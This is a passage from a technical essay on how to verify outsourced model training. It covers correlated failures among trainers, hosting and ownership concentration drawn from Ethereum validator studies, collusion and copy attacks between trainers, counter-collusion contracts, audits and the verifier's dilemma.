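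The experiment used one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson say that the result may not extend to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing some critics of misstating what they had done. The experiment also counted programs as failing together whenever they erred on the same input, even if they were wrong in different ways. Two trainers with separately written software would return identical wrong weights only if they made exactly the same mistake, so when both failed on the same job, their weights would often differ and cause a dispute.

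Still, the result suggests that choosing trainers with different owners in different countries is not enough to keep them from failing together. For example, both trainers might misread the same ambiguous setting in the client's specification.

Trainers could reduce the risk of sharing a library bug by using separately written libraries that follow one exact specification, including the order of every addition. Ethereum already works roughly this way, with several programs that implement the same rules and must produce the same results. A bug in one library would then cause a dispute. But the referee would need a way to tell which library was wrong, because if it used the faulty one, it would rule against the honest trainer.

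### What Ethereum's operators share

No comparable measurements exist for training networks, but researchers have studied Ethereum's validators in detail. These are accounts that each lock up at least 32 ETH, the chain's currency, and vote on new blocks. If more than a third of them go offline, for example because something they all depend on fails, the chain can no longer finalise blocks.

*Quantifying Ethereum Energy Consumption via Network Mapping* (Costa Hackspacher, Trautwein and colleagues, 2026) compared the internet addresses of 6,934 computers reached on the Ethereum network in June 2026 with those of fourteen hosting companies, and identified a host for only 3,289. The German company Hetzner hosted 1,149, Amazon 849 and the French company OVH 768, together about 40% of the whole sample. The crawler ran from Germany, which may have inflated the European share. A July 2026 count in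 *New report maps Ethereum's climate footprint with new precision* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2026) puts 64% of about 8,522 computers in cloud or enterprise data centres.

The Ethereum Foundation (2026) describes the same network as diverse, with no hosting provider or country holding a dominant share. The two counts are consistent with this if "dominant" means more than half. But the counts are of computers rather than validators, and one computer can run any number of validators.

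In *Deanonymizing Ethereum Validators*, Heimbach, Vonlanthen and colleagues (2024) found a way to count the validators themselves. By default, a computer on the network relays votes from only 2 of 64 groups. If it repeatedly sends one validator's votes from many other groups, that validator probably runs on it. With four listening computers, they located more than 15% of all validators in three days in May 2024. About half of the computers with validators were in the cloud, but they ran around 90% of the validators. Amazon alone had 19%, and a single computer ran 19,390.

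They also found five cases in which one machine ran validators for two staking pools (services that combine many customers' deposits) because both pools had hired the same operator. A training client could make the same mistake by hiring two companies that subcontract to a third.

Concentration by country also depends on what is counted. Cambridge Judge Business School puts 31% of Ethereum's computers in the United States, just under the critical third, while the research firm Four Pillars puts 38% of Ethereum's validators there, which is above it. Operators in the same country can also face the same legal claims. The Block's *Cambridge research puts 31% of Ethereum node activity in the US* (2026) reports that in 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission argued that it had jurisdiction over Ethereum because most of the network's computers were in the United States.

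Software is more concentrated than hosting. eth2book's *Part 2*, an introduction to Ethereum's design, says the chain is most robust when no single program runs more than a third of the validators. In *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot*, Data Always (2025) found that the share of block-proposal turns in which validators used only Lighthouse, the most popular program, rose from 26% to 39% during 2025. This covers only validators connected to one relay service, but Costa Hackspacher and colleagues found Lighthouse on 48% of the 3,110 computers whose software they could fully identify.

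Prysm, a rival program to Lighthouse, had an outage in early December 2025. Data Always saw no meaningful rise in the use of Lighthouse over the next two weeks. Operators apparently tolerate a shared failure more readily than they change their software.

### Who owns the machines that trainers rent

Trainers need GPUs or similar chips, and a few companies own most of them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If a network drew two chips at random from the world's supply, the chance that both belonged to the same one of these companies would be at least 0.71² ÷ 5, or about 10%. The chance would be higher if the five companies owned unequal shares.

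This overstates the problem in one respect, because the companies keep much of that capacity for themselves and Meta has no cloud business. There are also many sellers. Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) tracked 209 providers of rented GPUs in *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*, and the 84 they rated made up 95% of the market by volume.

The seller may not be the company that runs the machine, though. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents computing power from smaller AI clouds and passes it on to its own customers. Those smaller clouds often rent their data centres too. CoreWeave, the largest of them, had 49 data centres in March 2026 and leased essentially all of them from other companies, according to Measured AI's *Neoclouds*. One trainer could therefore buy from Microsoft and another from CoreWeave, and both could end up in the same building. A client that wants separate hosts has to ask who sold the computing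 time, who owns the chips and who owns the building.

### Two deposits, one owner

Two deposits don't prove that two different people made them, because one person can lock up the money for both as easily as two people can.

Suppose one owner secretly controls 200 of the 1,000 accounts in a training network, and the network draws two accounts at random for each job. The owner gets both places in about 4% of jobs. The owner can do honest work in all the others and build a perfect record. When both places go to the owner's accounts, the owner can submit the same fake result twice and make $23,000, compared with $4,000 for two honest runs.

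Raising the deposit doesn't make this fraud riskier, since the owner can't lose it without a dispute. It only makes 200 accounts more expensive to hold, because the money could earn interest elsewhere. The network could instead choose accounts in proportion to their deposits, so that splitting the same money among more accounts wouldn't win more places. But an owner with 20% of the deposits would still get both places about 4% of the time. A rule that the same account can't fill both places would stop only owners with a single account.

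Networks can look for signs of common ownership. To test their results, Heimbach and colleagues grouped Ethereum accounts by the addresses that paid their deposits and collected their fees, and by whether the account numbers were consecutive. A training network could run similar checks, but they would catch only careless owners. Stronger evidence requires company records or personal identification. Asking for these excludes people who want to remain anonymous and can still miss an owner who works through others.

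### Assigning the job

An attacker has less control over who gets a job if the network fixes the rules before anyone knows the outcome. A reasonable order is:

1. The network closes the list of eligible accounts, with their declared owners, hosts and software.
2. The client commits to the job by publishing a hash of the full specification.
3. A random number that nobody could predict or influence picks the trainers.
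4. If two of them declare the same owner or host, the network replaces one with another random draw.

If the list of trainers stayed open, an attacker could register extra accounts whenever a valuable job appeared. The client must not be able to withdraw the job after seeing the draw, because it could then keep resubmitting it until it got the trainers it wanted.

Random assignment alone can pick two trainers that use the same hosting company. In the June 2026 sample of Ethereum computers, two chosen at random would share Hetzner, Amazon or OVH as their host about 5.5% of the time. The fourth step prevents this if the declarations are true.

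A useful declaration covers more than the host. One operator interviewed for *Decentralization* (2025), a survey of people who run blockchain computers, wanted each validator to have a different owner and slightly different hardware, and perhaps a different operating system and fibre-optic carrier. Another added the country where the company is based. The Validator Beat questionnaire, sent to Ethereum operators in 2026, asks what share of their validators depends on their most-used software, host and region. Validator Beat's scoring treats having more than a third of an operator's validators at one host, or more than half in one region, as a danger sign. These would be good questions for trainers as well.

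Declarations become less reliable once they affect income. *GPoS* (2025), which proposes that blockchains consider location when choosing validators, estimates location from internet addresses and assumes that validators currently have no strong incentive to hide it. A trainer who could win more jobs by appearing to work in an under-represented country would have such an incentive, and could get an address there by renting a cheap server to relay their traffic.

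Attestation, in which a secure chip signs a statement about the code it ran, is harder to fake. The statement identifies the software, and if every chip has its own signing key, the network can also detect when two accounts use the same machine. But attestation can't show who owns or rents the chip. Requiring attestation would also make all trainers depend on the same few chip makers, so a flaw in one maker's design would become a common cause of failure.

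### Caps and reserved places

A network that assigns work can limit concentration directly. Lido, a large Ethereum staking pool, assigns its customers' deposits to separate operators. At the end of 2025, it had divided the validators in its selected group evenly among 36 operators, with a target of no more than about 1% each. It also reserves up to 5% of its deposits for a scheme that anyone can join, and 345 operators had qualified for it as identified members of the community. No single program for voting on blocks ran more than 33% of Lido's validators.

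Ethereum as a whole has not achieved that last result, which suggests that direct assignment may work better than relying on operators to diversify on their own. A training network could similarly cap each host's share of jobs and reserve one place in every job for a trainer outside the large clouds.

Reserving a place for an outsider can increase the risk if outsiders are less trustworthy. Suppose two trainers share a host and the client is choosing a third. If the third is also at that host, the risk is 1.8%. If it is an outsider from a pool that is also 20% dishonest, the risk is 1.03%. But if half of the outsiders are dishonest, the risk is 2.5%, which is higher than with all three trainers at the same host. With these figures, the outsider is the better choice only if its chance of being dishonest is below about 35%. A small reserved pool is particularly vulnerable because an attacker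 needs relatively few accounts to take over most of it.

### Penalties that grow when many fail

The remedies described so far require someone to know which trainers are connected. A correlation penalty avoids this requirement by charging each participant more when many others fail at the same time. An owner's mistakes tend to affect all of its accounts at once, so a hidden group of accounts pays more than the same number of independent ones.

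Ethereum already punishes proven misconduct more heavily when it is widespread, and drains the deposits of absent validators if so many are missing that the chain stops finalising. Buterin's March 2024 proposal, *Supporting decentralized staking through more anti-correlation incentives*, extends the idea to ordinary missed votes. For each of Ethereum's 12-second slots, the proposal divides the number of missed votes by the average for the previous 32 slots and multiplies the penalty by the result, up to a maximum of four. If the average is 30 and a host's failure raises the number to 90, every validator that missed its vote pays triple the usual penalty. If the number rises to 300, the cap limits the penalty to four times the usual amount.

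Buterin first checked whether groups of validators with the same operator fail together. He compared pairs from these groups with pairs from artificial groups, in which he had replaced members with random validators of similar reliability. Brief lapses coincided 78% more often in the real groups than in the artificial ones (14.9 million times versus 8.4 million), but longer absences coincided only 7% more often.

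The effect on penalties was small. Under a flat penalty, small operators paid about 1.4 times as much per validator as large ones because they missed more votes. The proposal gives a ratio of about 1.3 under the new rule, but its own table shows a fall from 1.42 to 1.40. Buterin called the work preliminary and asked others to replicate it. Toni Wahrstätter still presented the idea as a proposal in *Anti-Correlation Penalties*, a talk at an Ethereum developer conference in November 2024.

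Commenters on the proposal said that large professional operators can afford several hosts, several programs and staff on call day and night, while a home operator usually has one of each. Operators in Latin America and Africa already miss votes regularly because of poor internet connections, so harsher penalties might drive them out and make the network less diverse. Another commenter observed that Ethereum's heavy penalty for mass absence had done little to make operators vary their software. Commenters also disagreed about whether it is fair to punish honest validators for a failure they share with others. One argued that it is, because validators choose their own software and cloud provider.

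For training, the bigger limitation is that a correlation penalty works only on failures that everyone can see. A missed vote on Ethereum is public, and so is a trainer's missed deadline, but two trainers who submit matching fake results appear to have succeeded, so they aren't penalized. A training network could therefore use correlation penalties against outages. It would count missed deadlines across all its jobs, because two trainers on one job are too few to reveal a pattern.

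One reply to Buterin suggests charging operators less for a shared failure if they declared their connection beforehand, so that the penalty also discourages hidden ownership. An honest company with ten training accounts would then save money by revealing that it owns them all, and the network could avoid assigning two of them to the same job. An owner who planned to submit matching fakes would still hide the connection.

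## Making collusion between trainers unprofitable

If two trainers return the same false result, nobody starts a dispute and both get their deposits back. Systems that check the output of finished models can have the same problem. *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) requires deposits from the provider of a result and from the verifiers who check it, but a dispute starts only if a verifier disagrees, so no deposit is at risk if every verifier colludes with the provider.

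One way to close the gap is to pay trainers to betray each other.

### What betrayal has to pay

In the illustrative job, two trainers who agree to submit the same fake make $11,000 each, while two honest trainers make $2,000 each. If one colluder instead runs the job properly and wins the dispute, it earns $2,000 plus a share of its partner's deposit, so it makes more than it would by colluding only if that share exceeds $9,000. If the winner gets half the deposit, the deposit must exceed $18,000. (Giving it the whole deposit would let a cheater recover its money by challenging itself.) The winner also spends $526 on the dispute, so unless somebody reimburses it, the minimum deposit is about $19,050.

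With deposits of $24,000, the exposer receives $12,000. Leaving out the cost of the dispute, the two trainers' profits are:

| | B runs the job | B submits the agreed fake |
|---|---|---|
| **A runs the job** | A $2,000, B $2,000 | A $14,000, B −$25,000 |
| **A submits the agreed fake** | A −$25,000, B $14,000 | A $11,000, B $11,000 |

Each trainer makes more by running the job, whatever the other does. Both therefore work honestly, although each would have made $9,000 more if both had cheated. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after two suspects who would both do better by staying silent but who each gain by confessing.

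A deposit of $10,000 would not have this effect. The exposer would make only $7,000, so a trainer would do best to copy whatever it expected its partner to do. Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues described this problem in *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation* (2008), for a client who checks the work only when contractors disagree. There are then two equilibria, situations in which no contractor gains by changing its behaviour alone. The contractors can all be honest or all be lazy, and they make more money if they are all lazy.

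Belenkiy and colleagues' main remedy is a bounty for catching a cheat. They also consider relying on a few contractors who are honest regardless of money, and setting fines according to the chance that one of them is in the group. They have in mind an honest share of 1% to 10%. In the illustrative job, if everyone else submits the same fake and there is no bounty, cheating stops paying when the deposit exceeds $9,000/*h* − $12,000, where *h* is the honest share. The threshold is $78,000 for a share of 10% and $888,000 for 1%, so the bounty is much cheaper. Honest trainers are also a weak deterrent if cheats can ask their partners beforehand whether they are willing to join them.

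### The client's contract

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*, turned the bounty into a smart contract and then worked out how colluders would respond. A client hires two cloud providers to run the same job, and a trusted third party can rerun the whole job if necessary. Their "Prisoner's contract" works as follows:

1. Both providers lock up a deposit *d* before a first deadline.
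2. Both deliver their results before a second deadline.
3. If the results match, the client pays each provider its fee *w* and returns the deposits. If they differ, or only one arrives, the third party reruns the job for a fee *ch*.
4. A provider whose result is wrong or missing loses its deposit. If the other provider was right, it receives its fee, its own deposit and a bonus of *d* − *ch*.

Dong and colleagues assume that a fake costs nothing, so a successful colluder keeps the whole fee *w*. A provider that spends *c* on running the job while its partner cheats makes *w* − *c* + *d* − *ch*. This is more than *w* if

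*d* > *c* + *ch*

Under this condition, the game provably has only one sequential equilibrium, in which both providers do the work. In a sequential equilibrium, each player follows the plan that is best for it at every decision point, given its beliefs about moves it could not see.

The third party makes the scheme expensive. Dong and colleagues assume that *ch* is more than twice the fee, since otherwise the client would hire the third party instead. For the illustrative job, *ch* would be over $24,000 and each deposit over $34,000. Refereed delegation avoids most of this cost because its referee reruns only one operator.

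### The colluders' contract

A prisoner's dilemma deters collusion only if the players cannot make binding promises to each other. Newcastle University's *Smart Counter-Collusion Contracts for Verifiable Cloud Computing (2/2)* (2017), a blog post about the research, explains that a rational player will believe a partner's promise only if they can see that breaking it would leave the partner worse off than keeping it.

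Two trainers can use a smart contract of their own to enforce an agreement to submit the same fake result. The ringleader, who proposes the fraud, locks up a side deposit *t* and a bribe *b*, and the follower locks up *t*. If both submit the fake, they get their side deposits back and the follower also gets the bribe. If only one of them keeps the agreement, that one gets all the money in the side contract. The side contract reads the results from the client's contract, so the colluders don't have to trust each other.

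Suppose the bribe in the example job is $1,000. The ringleader makes $10,000 from the fraud and the follower makes $12,000, both far more than the $2,000 for honest work. A trainer that exposed its partner would receive $14,000 but lose its side deposit, and the ringleader would also lose the bribe. A side deposit of just over $3,000 is enough to make betrayal less profitable than colluding for both, and it costs the colluders almost nothing because they get it back.

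Dong and colleagues require a larger side deposit:

*t* > *z* + *d* − *b*

where *z* is what an exposer makes under the client's contract. This makes it best for the follower to submit the fake even if it expects the ringleader to break the agreement, because the ringleader's forfeited money would more than cover the client's penalty. In the illustrative job, counting the $1,000 cost of a fake, the side deposit has to exceed $38,000. If the bribe is also smaller than the cost of honest work, the only equilibrium is the one the client fears: the ringleader proposes the fraud, the follower accepts and both submit the fake.

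The client could offer a bigger bonus, but the colluders could raise their side deposit by the same amount. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this escalation could continue forever.

### The traitor's contract

To escape the loop, they pay the follower to report the fraud secretly while appearing to take part in it. The steps are:

1. The follower waits until the ringleader has put its money into the side contract.
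2. The follower reports the fraud to the client and signs a "Traitor's contract". Only then does it join the side contract.
3. It submits the agreed fake under the client's original contract, so it keeps its side deposit and earns the bribe.
4. It also runs the job properly and delivers the correct result under the Traitor's contract.
5. The client starts a dispute even though the two original results match. Both trainers lose their deposits, but the client refunds the traitor's, pays its fee and adds a reward.

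The follower reports only after the ringleader has committed money. Otherwise, the ringleader could still do honest work and make the report look false. Only the first trainer to report can become the traitor. To discourage false reports, the traitor must deposit the third party's fee, which it loses if neither trainer cheated.

With a reward of $12,000, a follower who reports the fraud receives $25,000 in fee, reward and bribe. It spends $11,000 on the honest run and the fake, leaving $14,000, compared with $12,000 for keeping quiet. The ringleader loses $26,000. A trainer that foresees this will not propose the fraud, and Dong and colleagues prove that honest work by both trainers is again the only equilibrium. The reward must exceed $10,000, slightly more than simple exposure requires, because a follower who reports pays for a fake as well as an honest run. If the reward equals half a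 deposit, the deposit must exceed $20,000.

The contract works well with refereed delegation. When two trainers submit the same fake result, the referee has no disagreement to settle, but the traitor's private result provides the honest side of a dispute. When the referee finds the first wrong step in the ringleader's run, the verdict also applies to the traitor's identical fake, and nobody has to rerun the whole job.

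The contracts themselves are cheap. Dong and colleagues ran all three on Ethereum, and each cost less than $1 at 2017 prices.

### How colluders could still protect themselves

The proof assumes a side deposit above the $38,000 threshold, but the colluders choose the size of the deposit. If they choose $3,500, a ringleader who expects the follower to report can switch to the correct result at the last moment, forfeit $4,500 in side deposit and bribe, and collect the client's $12,000 bonus for exposing the follower. The Traitor's contract then pays the follower its fee but does not refund its deposit, so the follower loses $18,500. A follower who fears this may decide not to report.

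Colluders could also add a clause to their side contract that destroys both side deposits whenever matching results lead to a dispute. This could deter reporting because a client who pays for matching results without checking them has no reason to dispute them unless someone has reported a fraud. Reporting improves the follower's position by only $2,000 in the illustrative job, so a side deposit slightly above that would remove the incentive to report. Dong and colleagues argue that a counter-contract is pointless once the third party is involved, because a provider's payoff then depends only on whether it cheated, but this is true only of payments under the client's contracts, not of payments between the colluders.

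A newer proposal, *Smart Reputation-Based Counter-Collusion Contracts for Cloud Verification* by Wang, Ren and Song, lets a provider publicly report an invitation to collude earlier, before signing anything with the ringleader. The provider then has no side deposit to lose, whatever the terms of the side contract.

### One owner, outside money and repeated dealing

Dong and colleagues model the two providers as separate parties who each care only about their own profit, and all their contracts depend on this assumption. If one owner controls both trainers, the bonus for exposing the other trainer is paid from the owner's own deposit, so a bigger bonus doesn't help. In the illustrative job, an owner who let one account expose the other would lose $11,000 instead of making $23,000. Either the network has to detect common ownership when it assigns the job, or someone outside the pair has to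 check the result.

Adding trainers makes collusion between separate owners harder but doesn't solve this problem by itself. With three trainers, an exposer could receive half of two deposits, so deposits of just over $9,000 would be enough. According to Dong and colleagues, Küpçü extended the scheme of Belenkiy and colleagues to larger groups. In *Delegate*, Biçer and Küpçü (2026) point out that earlier schemes either cover only two contractors or lack a proof of security against contractors who cooperate fully. They offer a protocol for larger groups and prove it secure against coalitions. If a coalition includes every contractor, though, comparing their answers cannot reveal anything, so a client would need other evidence.

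The contracts also don't account for money from third parties, such as a bribe from the client's rival. If someone who wants a backdoor in the model offers each trainer $50,000, the exposer's bonus would have to exceed $59,000 and the deposit $118,000. Dong and colleagues suggest raising the deposit until it exceeds any outside benefit, but the client has no good way of knowing what a backdoor is worth to an attacker.

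They leave repeated dealings to future work, and this may be the most serious omission for a training network, where the same trainers could meet many times. Suppose that after each shared job there is a probability *δ* that the two trainers will share another, and that a betrayed trainer never colludes with its betrayer again. Collusion is worth $9,000 more than honesty to each of them on every shared job. Betrayal therefore pays only if the bonus exceeds

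$9,000 / (1 − *δ*)

which is $9,000 times the number of shared jobs they can expect, including the current one. The $12,000 bonus stops working once *δ* reaches 25%. If the trainers expect ten shared jobs, the bonus has to exceed $90,000 and the deposit $180,000. They don't need a side contract at all, since the prospect of future fraud keeps them loyal.

Random assignment helps prevent collusion between small trainers. In a network of 1,000 accounts, two particular accounts would share about one job in 500,000. But two companies with 200 accounts each would share about 8% of all jobs, so on a busy network they could count on being assigned to the same job again.

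Wang and colleagues also argue that repeated tasks build trust between colluders, which defeats schemes based on deposits. They add a reputation certificate that the contract updates after each job, so that a provider caught cheating loses future work. Repeated work then gives providers a reason to be honest, but only if someone discovers the fraud. Two trainers who always return matching fake results and never betray each other would still build excellent reputations.

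Duan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DeRelayL*, propose a different kind of network, in which participants take turns training a shared model and both the new trainer and the model's current owner put down deposits. They expect honest participants who notice cheating to counter collusion by following only the honest branch of the blockchain. They also argue that collusion brings only short-term benefits, while honest participants will share increasingly powerful models. That argument is plausible when trainers get to keep the model, but less reassuring for a client whose trainers have no use for it after they are paid.

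### Copying another trainer's answer

A trainer can avoid the work without colluding with the other trainer. If trainers submit their results to a smart contract on a public blockchain, the second can wait for the first to submit its hash and then submit the same one. Nabi (2020), in *Verifiable Computation using Smart Contracts*, found this "copy attack" when adapting refereed delegation to Ethereum. The copier is paid without doing the work, and if the first result is wrong, the contract still accepts it and pays both trainers because their answers match.

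In the illustrative job, a second trainer that copies the first trainer's result makes $12,000 at no cost. An honest second trainer makes $2,000, or $14,000 if it exposes a fake. Honest work therefore pays better only if the second trainer believes the first result is more than 83% likely to be fake. A first trainer that expects its partner to copy can also submit a fake safely, even if the two have never spoken.

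Küpçü and Safavi-Naini's *Smart Contracts for Incentivized Outsourcing of Computation* (2021) shows that copying responses defeats all earlier incentive schemes with proven correctness when a smart contract runs them. Its remedy combines two lightweight checks on the responses with rewards, fines and bounties.

Nabi instead checks that both providers have a record of the run. Each submits the root of a Merkle tree over all its intermediate states. When the results match, the contract requires each provider to submit a Merkle proof for a different position. A provider that copied the other's submission has the root but not the tree beneath it, so it can't produce the proof.

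Commit-then-reveal prevents the copier from seeing the answer in time:

1. Each trainer joins together the job number, its own account name, its result hash and a long random secret. It submits only the hash of this combination.
2. After the deadline for these commitments, each trainer reveals the items, and the contract checks that they produce the hash it submitted.

Without the account name, a trainer could submit a copy of its partner's commitment, wait for the partner to reveal the items and then repeat them. The name makes the copy open only under the partner's account. The secret prevents anyone from testing a guess against the commitment, which would be easy if the client had ordered the same job before. A trainer that commits but never reveals must also lose its deposit. Otherwise, a cheater could look at its partner's answer and withdraw if the two differed.

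Biçer and Küpçü also use commitments, and they distinguish this approach from earlier ones that only made copying unprofitable.

No commitment can stop a trainer from sharing its result privately. Khouzani, Pham and Cid (2014), in *Incentive Engineering for Outsourced Computation in the Face of Collusion*, mention that contractors with enforceable agreements might pass an honest result to one another. In the illustrative job, two trainers could do one run and both submit the correct result, making $7,000 each instead of $2,000. Neither could expose the other, because the result is correct, and the trainer that did the run could share its whole Merkle tree so that its partner also passes Nabi's check. The client would get the right model but would have paid $12,000 for a second run that never happened. If a hardware fault had corrupted the only real run, the client would have had no way to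 detect it.

### Auditing results that agree

An outside audit can catch two trainers who submit the same false result, even if neither betrays the other. When the two results match, the client sometimes hires a third trainer as an auditor to rerun the job. If the auditor's result differs, the referee settles the dispute in the usual way, with the auditor in the role of the honest trainer.

Khouzani and colleagues work out how often this has to happen. With a reward *r*, a cost *c*, a fine *F* and a probability *ν* of auditing matching results, honest work is at least as profitable as collusion if

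*r* − *c* ≥ *r*(1 − *ν*) − *Fν*

This simplifies to *ν* ≥ *c*/(*r* + *F*). For the example job, with deposits of $24,000, the minimum *ν* is 28%, or 25% after counting the $1,000 cost of a fake. If a fifth of the auditors are dishonest and confirm whatever they check, the 25% minimum rises to 31%.

Audits also work against a single owner of both trainers. If the owner submits the same fake result from both accounts, honest work becomes equally profitable when the chance of an audit reaches 26%. Audits make deposits useful again. With a 10% audit rate, a deposit of $83,000 on each account would deter such an owner.

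Even infrequent audits make betrayal more attractive to separate trainers. With $24,000 deposits and a 10% audit rate, a colluder's expected profit falls from $11,000 to $7,400, so the bonus an exposer needs falls from $9,000 to $5,400. How often a client should routinely audit also depends on who pays and how common fraud is.

Khouzani and colleagues show that a client who relies on audits alone to prevent collusion should not hire a second trainer. The audits have to deter cheating whether the client hires one trainer or two, so paying a second trainer adds no deterrence. In the illustrative job, auditing a quarter of results at $12,000 per audit adds an average of $3,000 per job, bringing the client's total to $15,000 with one trainer and $27,000 with two.

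They find that two trainers and a bounty can still be the cheapest arrangement when audits are expensive and fines are small. This requires the largest enforceable fine to be less than the cost of an audit minus the cost of an honest run. Here that difference is only $2,000, so with a $24,000 deposit a single audited trainer is cheaper.

Khouzani and colleagues assume that contractors are lazy rather than malicious. Suppose instead that 20% of trainers will sabotage the model whatever it costs them, and that auditors are honest. If a client hires one trainer and audits 25% of jobs, it will accept a sabotaged model 15% of the time. Hiring two independently chosen trainers without audits reduces this to 4%, even if all saboteurs return the same fake, and adding the same audits reduces it to 3%. A client worried about backdoors therefore has more reason to pay for a second trainer than one worried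 only about laziness.

Auditors can also copy, since one that knows the two earlier results can confirm them without running the job and save $10,000. To prevent this, the trainers should reveal their results only to the client until the auditor has committed to its own. Dong and colleagues' contracts already work similarly, with commitments on the blockchain and results sent privately to the client. The client can then order the audit as if it were an ordinary job, so that the auditor doesn't know anyone else has run it.

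## Paying for checks when fraud is rare

An auditor who reruns the illustrative job spends $10,000 and, if most trainers are honest, usually finds nothing wrong. An auditor whose pay depends on finding fraud would do better to skip the work. Once trainers realise this, fraud becomes profitable again. This problem, called the verifier's dilemma, arises wherever someone has to look for rare fraud.

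### The dilemma as a game

Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, model the dilemma as a game between two players. A claimant posts a true or false claim about the state of a rollup, and a checker decides whether to check it. Four amounts of money matter:

- *C* is the cost of checking one claim.
- *R* is the claimant's deposit, which goes to the checker if the checker exposes a false claim.
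- *L* is what the checker loses if it lets a false claim through, typically its own deposit.
- *U* is what the claimant gains if a false claim goes through. On a rollup, this could be all the money held there.

| | False claim | True claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Checker checks** | Checker *R* − *C*, claimant −*R* | Checker −*C*, claimant 0 |
| **Checker does not check** | Checker −*L*, claimant *U* | Both 0 |

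The checker would save money by not checking if the claimant never lied, but the claimant would lie if the checker never checked. As long as *C* is less than *R* + *L*, the game has no equilibrium in which each player sticks to one action. In equilibrium, each player chooses at random, with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between its two options.

Let *π* be the probability that a claim is false. Checking earns *πR* − *C* on average, and not checking loses *πL*. The checker is indifferent when *πR* − *C* = −*πL*, which gives

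*π* = *C*/(*R* + *L*)

Let *α* be the probability that the checker checks. A false claim earns the claimant (1 − *α*)*U* − *αR* on average, while a true claim earns nothing. The claimant is indifferent when these are equal, which gives

*α* = *U*/(*R* + *U*)

Fraud therefore never disappears, but it can become very rare. In Mamageishvili and Felten's example, a check costs $1, the claimant deposits $1 million, the checker deposits $100,000, and $1 billion is at stake. About one claim in 1.1 million is false, and the checker checks 99.9% of the time, so a false claim gets through about once in a billion claims.

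If the claimant's deposit rose to $10 million, false claims would become about nine times rarer, but the checker would respond by skipping 1% of claims instead of 0.1%. The overall chance that a claim is false and gets through would therefore rise slightly.

Adding checkers doesn't help either. The claimant is indifferent only at one particular probability that somebody checks, so that probability stays at *U*/(*R* + *U*) however many checkers there are. Each one simply checks less often. Because those who find the same false claim have to share the reward, checking is worthwhile only if false claims are more common. With the same amounts as before, Mamageishvili and Felten get these results:

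| Checkers | Each one checks | Somebody checks | False claims per million | Undetected per billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 96.8% | 99.9% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 68.3% | 99.9% | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 12 | 43.7% | 99.9% | 5.3 | 5.3 |

Twelve checkers are thus about six times worse than one that never goes offline. A rollup may still want several, because if it relied on a single checker and that checker failed, nobody would be checking. If two of the twelve dropped out unexpectedly, the chance that somebody checks would fall only to 99.7%.

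Mamageishvili and Felten also consider outsiders who put down no deposit and can challenge a claim that the official checker has missed. With one official checker, outsiders never check in equilibrium. False claims are just common enough to make checking worthwhile for the official checker, who has priority for the reward and would lose a deposit by not checking. An outsider, who is paid only if the official checker has not checked, would not earn enough to cover the cost of checking. The same problem should arise in a training network that leaves checking to volunteers.

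Conway and colleagues find the same rate of cheating, *C*/(*R* + *L*), for opML, their system for checking the output of finished models. Their checking rate is (*B* + *C*)/(*B* + *S*), where *B* is the gain from cheating and *S* is the provider's deposit. The numerator has an extra *C* because a provider that cheats also saves the cost of the computation. This saving matters little for an answer that costs a tenth of a cent to compute, but in training it can be the main reason to cheat.

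Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, lets the checker challenge a claim without looking at it first, at the risk of losing a deposit. If looking is free, the only equilibrium is the intended one, in which claimants are honest and nobody challenges them. If looking costs anything, this is no longer an equilibrium, because a checker facing an honest claimant would rather not look. Landis counts a system as secure only if the intended behaviour is its only equilibrium, so optimistic rollups fail. Mamageishvili and Felten judge security by how often a false claim gets through, and by that standard a rate of one in a billion is reassuring. The two papers disagree more about what counts as secure than about the game, and the choice of standard matters more when a check costs thousands of dollars.

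### The same game with a $10,000 check

A check costs $1 in the rollup example, but rerunning the illustrative training job costs $10,000. At that cost, 1% of results are false if *R* + *L* is $1 million. Lowering that to one in a million would take $10 billion in deposits for each job.

More realistic deposits give much worse results. If one trainer and one checker each deposit $24,000, the false-claim rate is $10,000/$48,000, or 21%. That rate applies only if the checker loses its deposit when it misses a fraud. Users of a rollup notice stolen money, but a client may never discover a backdoor. If missed frauds stay hidden, *L* is zero and the rate is 42%. If the checker also gets only half of a cheater's deposit, the rate is 83%.

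Mamageishvili and Felten expect real rollups to be safer than their model because some participants are altruistic or care about their reputation. Landis adds that frequent users may run a checker to protect their own funds, and that the checker gives traders and applications useful data. Such motives might be enough when checking costs $1 per claim, but they are unlikely to persuade anyone to spend $10,000 rerunning a stranger's fine-tuning job.

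### Paying for the work instead of the discovery

The simplest remedy is to pay the checker whether or not it finds an error. Refereed delegation does this when the client pays both trainers for a full run. The second trainer can't skip the work unnoticed, because it has to submit a result and a made-up one would start a dispute. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes a similar rule for general computing tasks, in which every party chosen for a task must submit a result and outsiders may also challenge. Paying both trainers removes the dilemma as long as they can't copy from each other or collude, but it adds $12,000 to the cost of every job.

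A client can save money by hiring the second party only some of the time. *Proof of Sampling* (2024) describes such a scheme for answers from finished models. After one server returns its answer, the protocol decides at random whether to send the same question to another. If it does and the answers match, both servers receive the full reward. The user has to compare the answers and gets part of a fee back when they match. In the illustrative job, the client would audit a single trainer at random. With deposits of $24,000, an audit rate of 28% is enough to make faking the run unprofitable.

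Other proposals keep dedicated checkers and make them prove from time to time that they are working. In Mamageishvili and Felten's attention test, the claimant at first publishes only a commitment to its result and a random challenge. Each checker computes the result itself, then hashes it with the challenge and its own secret key. If the hash falls below a set threshold, the checker has to post a short message. It gets paid for posting and loses its deposit if it fails to. A checker that skipped the computation can't tell whether it has to post.

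Let *P* be the chance that a checker has to post, *p* the payment for doing so and *c* the cost of posting. Working earns *P*(*p* − *c*) − *C* on average, and being lazy loses *PL*. A checker therefore prefers to work if

*P* > *C*/(*p* − *c* + *L*)

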